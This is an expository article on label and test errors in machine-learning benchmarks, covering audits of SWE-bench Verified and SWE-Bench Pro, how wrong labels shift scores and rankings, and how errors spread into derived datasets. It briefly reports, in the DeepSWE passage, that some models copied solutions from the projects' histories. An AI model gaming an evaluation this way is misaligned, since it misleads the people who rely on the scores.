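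The developer who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the line in the hidden tests that imports this function by name. Suppose a model writes equivalent code but calls its function `read_type_hint`. Its diagrams are correct, but the import fails with an error before Python runs any test in that file. The model fails the task, as it would have if it had changed nothing.

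Incomplete instructions can have the same effect. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three problems with a function that solves $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. The task describes only one of them, that the function misses the solution $x=0$ when $p$ divides $a$. The tests cover all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed on the other two.

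The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of misleading instructions. The instructions for a task from the OpenLibrary project specify a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Deciding whether a test is too weak can be harder. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, discuss a change to how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, and the original fix converts other values, such as numbers, to text. The benchmark's test uses only the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong and add a test with a non-text password. But their summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so a critic could call the new test too strict.

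### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove faulty tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people judging each one independently. They rated from 0 to 3 how incomplete the instructions were and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to exclude a task.

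The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for incomplete instructions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The filter also covered other problems and removed 68.3% of the tasks in total. One rejected task required a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified and published all the reviewers' ratings. It acknowledged that the filter probably removed some sound tasks.

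The review focused on faults that make a task unfairly hard. Reviewers could use a free-text field to report tests that were too easy to pass, but they did not rate every task for this.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for behaviour missing from the instructions in another 18.8%, while 5.1% had other faults.

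The 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. That selection favours faulty tasks, as Guo's filter favoured mislabelled ImageNet pictures. The audit does give a minimum for the whole set. It found 82 faulty tasks, and if the other 362 were all sound, the rate would be

$$\frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%.$$

The true rate is higher if any of the 362 are faulty. Weak tests in particular could be common among them, because they make a task easier to pass and so less likely to be audited.

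All 82 tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024, any one of whom could have excluded a task. The tasks may have passed because a person reading a test may not think of a different correct solution that it would reject. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified partly because every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

### Independent checks of SWE-bench Verified

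Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks for tests that demand more than the instructions state. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the instructions and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. A task counted as faulty only if both models answered no, which happened for 117 tasks (23%). Without the miscellaneous faults, the comparable minimum from OpenAI's audit is 75 tasks (15%).

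Aggarwal and Hu checked the method against 206 other judgements from existing human reviews and model results, some of which concerned tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark. The two models flagged 89% of the tasks known to have faulty tests and 4% of those known to be fine. At those rates, missed faults and false alarms nearly cancel out, and the corrected estimate for SWE-bench Verified is still about 22%. However, most of the 206 judgements were on clear cases, and the models may be less accurate on borderline ones.

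Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed. This does not prove that those patches were correct, because a looser test also accepts more wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher pass rate on flagged tasks is evidence that the flags were right, although Claude Opus 5.5 both judged the tests and rewrote them.

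Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for weak tests by examining patches that had passed. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all the developers' tests on patches from three coding tools, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also used a language model to write tests that would reveal differences in behavior between a tool's patch and the original fix, and found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behavior is not necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. Altogether, they estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

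Yu and colleagues put the figure higher. They wrote new tests for code that the existing ones did not reach. They also had a language model produce plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those that the existing tests accepted. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% (2,184 of 11,041) of the passing patches from the 30 best systems on the leaderboard. Yu and colleagues included steps to loosen any new test that was too closely tied to the original fix, but the Django example suggests that some of the rejections are open to dispute.

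The 11% and 19.8% are shares of patches, so they cannot be added to the 16.4% or 23% of tasks. A single task can also have both faults, if its tests require one function name and never check an important case.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes all the benchmark's tasks as "human-verified", which is a claim about process. To try to prevent faults like the one in the pylint task, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. If a test checks for a particular error message, for instance, the requirements are meant to include its exact words.

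GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with the additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid solutions when the instructions are less specific, although detailed requirements may also make the tasks themselves easier. They acknowledge that a correct solution can still fail the original tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported its own audit of the public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the public set.

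OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Both results are percentages of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%. But the 445 tasks that the filter passed received no deeper review, so both figures leave out any faults the filter missed. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

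Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks for tests that demand too much. This figure is less certain than their 23% for SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound and so could not measure the false alarm rate. Outsiders also cannot compare these flags with OpenAI's task by task, because OpenAI published the findings of its 2026 audits without the labels for individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

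### The makers' repairs

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark, made with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Each changed task appears once in the table, under the fault that its main edit addressed.

| Fault | Example | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
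| Requirement missing from the instructions | The test expects the app name "Sample", but a model following the instructions returns "Sample.app" | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | The instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another | 10 | 5 |
| Weak tests | The tests cover only the error cases of a new feature | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | The text goes through the original fix file by file | 18 | 4 |
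| Grading program or software environment | An unrelated failure in a test file fails a correct patch | 228 | 19 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

The changes affected 480 tasks, or 66%, but that is not an error rate. More than half of them concerned the grading program or its environment, and many of these only stopped it from running tests unrelated to the task. Some of the "other" edits fixed no fault. The first three rows of the table, which correspond most closely to OpenAI's four categories, add up to 190 tasks, or 26% of the public set. This is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review, but the two teams may not have objected to the same tasks.

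Dan and colleagues left the hidden tests almost unchanged and repaired the instructions. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions omitted, they added it to the instructions, or removed the task if stating the requirement would have given away the solution. To check a repair, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new instructions, and the repair stayed only if that patch passed. This check shows that the instructions are sufficient for at least one person, but not that every correct patch would pass or that every wrong one would fail.

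Models' failed attempts helped find the faults. In the last round of auditing, an AI agent and a human auditor compared the instructions with the tests and flagged 161 tasks. A review of failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 flagged 39 more. Engineers then checked all 200 and left 43 unchanged.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised tasks, and each task is solved by at least one leading system. The tests are therefore no longer impossible to pass, but one cannot tell from such high scores whether they are too weak. The repairs may also favor Claude Opus 5, because its failures were used to help find the faults.

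The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, or 25.7%, have incomplete instructions. The count includes requirements that most of the successful models ignored, so the official tests evidently did not enforce them. These gaps make it unclear what a correct solution should do, but they do not necessarily cause the tests to reject one.

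## How wrong labels change scores and rankings

A wrong label takes a point from a model that answers correctly and gives one to a model that makes the same mistake. Suppose a share $r$ of a test's labels are wrong. A model has accuracy $a$ on the correctly labelled items, and on the mislabelled ones it gives the published wrong answer with probability $b$. Its measured accuracy is then

$$m = (1-r)\,a + r\,b.$$

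A model that answers every item correctly has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores $1-r$, or 94% if 6% of the labels are wrong. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates the ceiling that wrong labels place on scores for a dataset used to detect when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. It estimates that 97.1% of the test labels are right, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. The best model scored 86.13%, so wrong labels were not yet what limited its score. The ceiling is approximate because three of the listener's judgements were wrong.

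Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the remaining failures. With 6% wrong labels and $b=0$, a model with 60% accuracy on sound items fails 43.6% of the test, and wrong labels cause about one in seven of those failures. A model with 99% accuracy on sound items fails 6.9% of the test, and wrong labels cause about six in seven of those failures.

By 2020, the best models were more accurate than ImageNet's original labels when both were judged by the new labels from Beyer and colleagues. The original labels would score about 90%, while a combination of three models scored 91.2%.

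### How a weaker model can take the lead

Suppose model A is right on 95% of the sound items and matches 2% of the wrong labels. Model B is right on 93% of the sound items but matches 40% of the wrong labels. With an error rate of 6%, their scores are

$$m_A = 0.94 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.02 = 89.4\%,$$
$$m_B = 0.94 \times 0.93 + 0.06 \times 0.40 = 89.8\%.$$

B scores higher overall although it is the weaker model. A gains 1.9 points over B on the correctly labelled items, but B gains 2.3 points over A on the mislabelled ones.

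If both models matched wrong labels equally often, A's lead would shrink slightly but could not reverse. A reversal requires

$$\frac{b_B-b_A}{a_A-a_B} > \frac{1-r}{r},$$

which means that B's advantage on the wrong labels must exceed A's advantage on the sound items by a factor that depends on the error rate:

| Error rate | Factor needed for a reversal |
|---|---|
| 3% | 32 |
| 6% | 16 |
| 12% | 7 |
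| 37% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 |

In the example, B's advantage is 38 points and A's is 2, a factor of 19.

Models can differ in $b$ because some have learned the annotators' habits better than others. Beyer and colleagues looked at ImageNet pictures labelled "desktop computer". Of these, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, and both objects have their own classes. A model that chose at random among the acceptable labels would pick "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two models that were strong at the time picked it for 71.1% of the pictures, and the older VGG-16 for 60%. The "desktop computer" labels are correct, but a model that can learn which of several correct labels the annotators preferred can presumably learn their regular mistakes too.

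A model may also have seen the test during training. It can then memorise the wrong answers in the key along with the right ones, which raises $b$ without making the model better at the task.

### The 2021 ranking experiment

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models on the original and corrected labels. The rankings barely changed over the whole test sets. They then compared the models on only the mislabelled items for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a different label (1,428 pictures on ImageNet). On these ImageNet pictures, the large model NASNet came first and the small ResNet-18 came last under the original, wrong labels, but ResNet-18 came first and NASNet 29th under the corrected ones. The CIFAR-10 models showed the same pattern.

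These results give actual values for $b$. ResNet-18 matched the wrong label on 6.5% of the pictures, while Xception, second only to NASNet, matched it on 17.7%. But the 1,428 pictures made up only 2.9% of those used in the comparison, so an 11-point difference on them changes the total score by about 0.3 points, which is too little to reorder models unless their scores are very close.

Northcutt and colleagues simulated a noisier test by keeping all the mislabelled pictures and removing others at random, which raised the mislabelled share. They then scored the models against the corrected labels. They report that ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the mislabelled share reached 9%, about six percentage points above the starting level. Reaching that share requires discarding about 70% of the other pictures. On CIFAR-10, an increase of five points was enough for VGG-11 to overtake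 the larger VGG-19.

The simulation changed only the mix of test pictures, without adding wrong labels or retraining any model. In a real dataset with more errors, the training labels would probably be worse too, and the models would have learned different patterns. The larger models stayed ahead of the smaller ones on the original labels, and the concern is that a developer who sees only those scores would choose the wrong model.

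The choice of pictures may also have favoured the smaller models. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 model to find the suspect labels, and each correction was that model's top prediction, confirmed by crowdworkers. A picture on which ResNet-50 agreed with the wrong label would rarely have entered the set, even if a larger model had recognised the mistake. The pattern also disappeared when a model's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses. Northcutt and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The larger models may have learned errors from the training labels, or their developers may have tuned them to the errors in the validation set.

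The 9% figure is doubtful. On the 1,428 pictures with corrected labels, ResNet-18 scored 82.4% and ResNet-50 scored 73.7%. For the two models to tie when such pictures make up 9% of the test set, ResNet-50 would have to lead by less than one point on the other pictures. It usually leads ResNet-18 by about six points on ImageNet, which would put the tie at around 40%.

### Do rankings survive?

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks produce reliable rankings but not reliable scores. Models' scores change even between similar datasets, but their order stays much the same, as it does between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the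 main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch (six designs, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025), the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on a set of newly collected pictures, now called ImageNet-V2. On one version of the set, the 13 models that had ranked highest on the original pictures each moved by at most one place in the ranking.

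There is also a theoretical argument. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider two models on a task with two possible labels. On a mislabelled item, a model matches the label exactly when it is wrong. If the label errors are independent of the models' mistakes, $b$ is therefore $1-a$, and the relation above becomes

$$m = r + (1-2r)\,a.$$

Errors of this kind multiply the gap between two models' scores by $1-2r$, where $r$ is the fraction of wrong labels, but do not change which model is ahead on average. With 6% wrong labels, a 2-point lead becomes 1.76 points.

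Dorner and Hardt also show when this protection fails. The ranking of two models depends on the items that only one of them gets right. It can reverse if the labels are less accurate on the items only the better model gets right than on the items only the worse model gets right. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a worse model that has trained on part of the test set.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined whether leaked test questions change rankings. It ranked 47 public language models on original test questions and again on paraphrases, which are harder to answer from memory. None of these models moved more than three places, but models that the researchers had deliberately trained on test material moved sharply.

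Stable rankings across datasets are only indirect evidence about label errors. ImageNet-V2 follows the original labelling procedure, so a model that has learned ImageNet's labelling patterns may score higher on both datasets as a result. ImageNot avoids this problem, but the six designs compared on it each marked a clear advance, so they are easier to rank than close competitors would be.

Rescoring the same models with corrected labels is a more direct test. Besides the 2021 comparison, Guo did this for ImageNet-Hard, where more than a third of the labels were probably wrong. The old and new rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.90, so about one pair of models in 20 changed order. Zhai and colleagues rescored four language models on HLE-Verified, and the models kept the same order.

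Correcting wrong labels can change rankings substantially, as it did on BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the items in an official BIRD subset. In one, the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. Jin and Zhu's team corrected 100 random items from BIRD's development set and tested 16 systems on both versions. Some systems moved by as many as nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

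The ranking on the 100 uncorrected items correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the sample was not unusual. The rankings on the uncorrected and corrected items correlated at only 0.32, which could be chance with 16 systems. Some corrections changed the question as well as the answer, so they may have raised the scores of systems that did poorly on unclear wording. With only 100 items, a few answers can reorder systems with close scores, but that would not explain a 19-point rise.

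The error rate probably explains much of the difference between these cases. At 3%, the weaker model's advantage on wrong labels must be 32 times the stronger one's lead on sound items to reverse the ranking. At 50%, it only has to exceed that lead. A high error rate does not always upset a ranking, as with ImageNet-Hard, where many models may match wrong labels about equally often. But it does make the ranking depend heavily on differences in $b$.

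Wrong labels are also more likely to change the order of models whose scores are close. Even when the correlation across dozens of models is high, the order at the top, where the gaps are smallest, can still be wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers tests of whether a program can identify the intended meaning of a word, warns that a few percent of wrong labels begin to decide the order when leading systems are within a point of each other.

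Hardt says the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models. The models have been trained on different amounts of material like the test, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

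### Label error and sampling error

Even a test with perfect labels gives an uncertain score, because its items are only a sample of those its creators could have chosen. For a score of 90% on $n$ random items, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/n}$. The table compares this margin with the effect of 3% wrong labels on a model whose answers never match them. Such a model would need 92.8% accuracy on the correctly labeled items to score 90% overall, so the wrong labels lower its score by 2.8 points.

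| Items in the test | Sampling error | Loss from 3% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 2.8 points |

On a test of 100 items, chance affects the score more than wrong labels do, so correcting the labels would not make the score precise. From about 450 items, wrong labels have the larger effect, and adding items with the same share of errors does not reduce it.

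Many popular benchmarks are so small that chance can determine which model ranks first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resampled each benchmark's tasks and ranked the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the two leading models each came first in only about 30% of the samples, and they shared the top group with 11 others whose likely rank ranges overlapped with theirs. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had several models in the top group. But resampling reuses the same tasks with the same faults, so the rank ranges do not include the effect of faulty tests.

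A larger test can make a wrong ranking more likely when label errors are concentrated on items where one model shares the annotators' mistakes. Suppose models A and B from the earlier example get different marks on 8.4% of the items. On a test of 1,000 items, B's expected lead of 0.4 points has a margin of error of ±1.8 points, so B would come out ahead about two times in three. With 100,000 items, the margin falls to ±0.18 points and B would almost certainly lead, even though A should rank higher. If the errors were random, so that A and B matched wrong labels equally often, the larger test would instead make it almost certain that A leads.

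If label errors are random, a larger test set can rank models more reliably even if more of its labels are wrong. Suppose a team can afford 1,500 labels from annotators who are right 80% of the time on a two-class task. It could label 1,500 items once each, or label 500 items three times each and take the majority. The majority labels would be right 89.6% of the time, and the expected gap between two models would be about 1.3 times as large. But with a third of the items, the sampling error would be about 1.7 times as large. The single labels would therefore rank the models more reliably, even though their error rate is 20%, compared with 10.4% for the majority labels. Dorner and Hardt prove that, under their assumptions and with a large enough budget, one label per item is the better choice for finding the better of two models.

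Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, used an automatic audit to estimate that 37% of the items in BIRD's development set have errors. They simulated how these errors affect the leaderboard and concluded that gaps of up to 5.09 points between systems are unreliable. Only 1 to 3 points separate the top systems, and they could not reliably distinguish the leader from the next 20.

### When the score itself matters

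A stable ranking is enough to choose between two models, but not to decide whether a model has passed a fixed level of ability. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks are increasingly used in regulation and to judge whether AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous. Dorner and Hardt make an exception to their advice for cases where the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If 10% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model never gives those wrong answers, a model that is right on 85% of the other questions scores 76.5%. The developer would conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary. Correcting the key could reverse that decision even if every model's rank stayed the same.

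Correcting label errors can change scores substantially. GPT-5.5's score on the hardest level of FrontierMath more than doubled between versions, mostly because of corrections, and the four models tested on HLE-Verified gained 8 to 10 points. Wrong answer keys usually make a model look less capable than it is, because models match wrong answers less often than right ones. Weak test programs in coding benchmarks make models look more capable than they are.

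Label errors can also reverse a scientific conclusion drawn from scores. Guo calculated whether 22 models that link images with text did better or worse on ImageNet-Hard than their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures would predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels, but 2.1 points better with the corrected ones.

A user who knows the error rate can partly undo its effect by solving the first equation for $a$:

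$$a = \frac{m - r\,b}{1-r}.$$

For the biology test, a score of 76.5% with $r=10\%$ and $b=0$ gives back the 85%. If the documentation supports only a range of 5% to 15% for the error rate, the result is between 80.5% and 90%, which still shows that the model has passed the threshold. If the documentation gives no error rate, the user cannot make this calculation, and a score a few points below the threshold does not show that the model falls short of it.

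## How errors pass from one dataset to the next

People build derived datasets by selecting, translating or altering items from an earlier dataset. They often keep the existing labels, since new ones cost money. If 30 labels in a dataset of 1,000 items are wrong and someone copies 400 items at random, the copy will have about 12 wrong labels. The maintainers of the original may later correct all 30, but the copy keeps its errors until someone corrects it too.

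Other ways of deriving a dataset change the number of errors. Keeping only the items that models fail raises the share of wrong labels, as it did in ImageNet-Hard. Translating a multiple-choice question leaves its answer key unchanged, so a wrong key is repeated in every language. Merging two datasets can create new errors if, for example, one counts pickups as trucks and the other does not. Corrections reach a derived dataset only if it is built from the corrected version, as NoiseBench was from CleanCoNLL, or if its creators apply the corrections afterwards.

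### ImageNet's pictures and ImageNet's classes

Volkov and colleagues distinguish test sets that reuse ImageNet's pictures and labels from those that apply its list of classes to new pictures. ImageNet-C reuses the validation set's pictures and labels, with distortions such as blur added to the pictures. The validation set includes the suspension bridge labelled "pier", so ImageNet-C contains several distorted versions of the bridge, all still labelled "pier". A user who can match the distorted copies with their original can correct all their labels at once. For ImageNet-Hard, Guo had to find the matches by comparing the pictures themselves.

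Test sets with new pictures, such as ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, inherit problems with ImageNet's classes, although they cannot contain copied label errors of this kind. For example, ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains striped tabby cats, oncillas (small South American wild cats) and tigers. Anyone who collects new pictures for "tiger cat" has to decide which animal it means, and no choice fits all of ImageNet's pictures.

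Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six of these sets without relabelling them. They used only pictures for which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, chose the same class. On ImageNet, they compared that class with their own corrected labels to find out how often both models make the same mistake. On each derived set, they compared it with the set's published labels. If the models share mistakes equally often on both, any additional disagreement must come from wrong labels. For ImageNet-V2, the two rates were 4.74% and 11.15%, and the models agreed on 6,801 pictures, so the estimate is

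$$(0.1115-0.0474)\times 6{,}801 \approx 436.$$

| Test set | Pictures | Disagreement with corrected ImageNet labels | Disagreement with the set's own labels | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
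| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds because they exclude every picture on which the models disagree with each other. They also conclude that errors pass into the derived sets at 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate. But that ImageNet rate is how often the two models contradict the corrected labels, not the share of ImageNet's original labels that are wrong.

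The estimates may also be too high. The corrected ImageNet labels accept any listed object in a picture, but a derived set usually accepts only one, so a correctly labelled picture of two objects can count as an error. ImageNet-A contains pictures that models had misclassified, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, so the two models probably make more mistakes on these sets than on ordinary photographs. The figures are a reason to check these sets by hand, but they do not measure how many errors came from ImageNet.

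### Apples, basketball and a hawk

Some errors in the language benchmarks that Land and Bikel audited can be traced question by question through the benchmarks' sources. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150, because the reference solution in effect gives one neighbour a single apple a day. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, kept this key. Its creators took the wrong options from mistakes made by 60 open models. None of the options is 240, so a model that solves the problem cannot choose the right answer.

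In another GSM8K question, a basketball player scores 14 points in one game and 4 in the next, but the answer key lists her total as 14. This time the right answer, 18, is one of GSM-MC's options, probably because models had answered 18 and the wrong key made that look like a mistake.

An error can also enter partway along the chain. The MMLU-Pro question whose key is 198.7 instead of 209.1 asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it hits the ground. Land and Bikel traced it through three datasets:

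| Dataset | What its creators did | Answer treated as right |
|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Published the problem with a numerical answer | 209.1 m |
| MMLU-Pro | Turned it into a ten-option question with the help of a language model | 198.7 m |
| JudgeBench | Paired two GPT-4o responses and preferred the one that matched the key | 198.7 m |

JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell a better response from a worse one. In this item, the preferred response ends with 198.7 and the other with 202.7, so both are wrong. JudgeBench used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to recheck which responses were correct, but that model also compared them with the key inherited from MMLU-Pro, so the recheck could not detect errors in the key.

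A derived dataset can also repeat one error many times. RM-Bench, another test of preferences between responses, has three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text and a formatted one. Land and Bikel found that a wrong preference in the original pair recurs in all the versions. Of the 27 items that every generative model failed, four came from one fraction problem in which the preferred response copies the expression incorrectly. Anyone counting errors in such a dataset should report how many separate source items the errors come from.

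### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Copied labels may also end up in the training data of the models being tested. Reward models score responses, and developers use the scores to train other models. Land and Bikel checked how often six reward models matched labels that their method flagged as probably wrong. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of these labels, compared with 38% for the others. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a match rate 40 percentage points higher on those labels adds two points to the total score.

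Land and Bikel consider two explanations plausible. The model's training data contains 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks or their sources. Alternatively, the benchmarks may have influenced the model less directly, if its developers used them to choose between versions or to design artificial training data. The model might also have learned the same habits as the people and programs that made the labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

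The model did not agree unusually often with wrong labels on factual multiple-choice tests, so the cause probably has to do with preference data. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, so Land and Bikel could not search it for the benchmark items. They treat the 78% as a reason to investigate, not proof that the model had seen the labels.

### How often researchers reuse datasets

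In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied dataset use from 2015 to 2020 in papers listed on Papers With Code. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For the median task, 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets created for a different task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose.

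Use was also concentrated on a few datasets. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one. The median rose over the period, reaching 0.60 by 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses for which the institution was known. A label error in a popular dataset can affect many papers, but correcting it at the source would also help more people than correcting an obscure dataset, provided the correction reaches them.

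These figures do not measure how often datasets inherit label errors. Researchers who train an image generator on ImageNet may ignore its labels, and others add new labels to old pictures. Koch and colleagues could not separate such cases from those in which researchers reused a whole dataset, including its labels. Reuse is also common in smaller fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of the 172 datasets in its sample of papers (67.4%) had already been published elsewhere.

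### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Even withdrawing a dataset, the most drastic correction a maintainer can make, often fails to stop its use. Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of videos recorded on its campus, in June 2019 after a public backlash. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers that used the data and were published after the takedown. Some of the research had probably begun earlier, but many of the papers appeared at leading conferences, where reviewers could have objected.

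In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), the same team analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or one of two face datasets. They found that derived datasets are one way a dataset can go on causing harm. For example, 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which consist of pictures from it, remain in wide use. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found that the field had no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset.

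Privacy and other ethical concerns led to these withdrawals, not wrong labels. Some researchers may have known about the withdrawals and used the data anyway. Users would have less reason to ignore a free list of corrected labels, but they are also less likely to hear about it, because a few corrections attract far less attention than a scandal.

### Lost licences and sources

To pass on a correction, somebody has to know which datasets came from which. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined how well this information survives. They audited 44 popular collections, containing 1,858 text datasets, that developers use to adapt language models to follow instructions. For each dataset, they gathered licence information from the hosting sites and papers. They then looked for a licence the creators had given the data itself and classified it by the uses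 it allowed. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers With Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. The audit reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%, so in most of these cases a licence existed but the site did not show it. Mahari and colleagues also report that the licence entries were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers With Code. They counted a dataset with no listed licence as too permissive if the auditors found that its creators had restricted its use.

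Their counts for Hugging Face make it possible to look at wrong licences alone. The site listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use:

| What the auditors found | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 38% |
| Only non-commercial or academic use allowed | 122 | 26% |
| No licence for the data | 164 | 35% |

Many of the errors seem to have arisen because contributors assumed that the licence for a project's code also covered its data. The 26% figure also depends on a disputed legal judgement. Mahari and colleagues classed data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models, but those terms may not bind people who only download the data.

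Repeated repackaging had also often obscured where the texts originally came from, so volunteers read about 500 papers to find out. The audit left out datasets related to common benchmarks such as MMLU and did not check any labels, so it provides no error rates. But it shows that even a licence, a single fact about a whole dataset, often gets lost or changed in copying.

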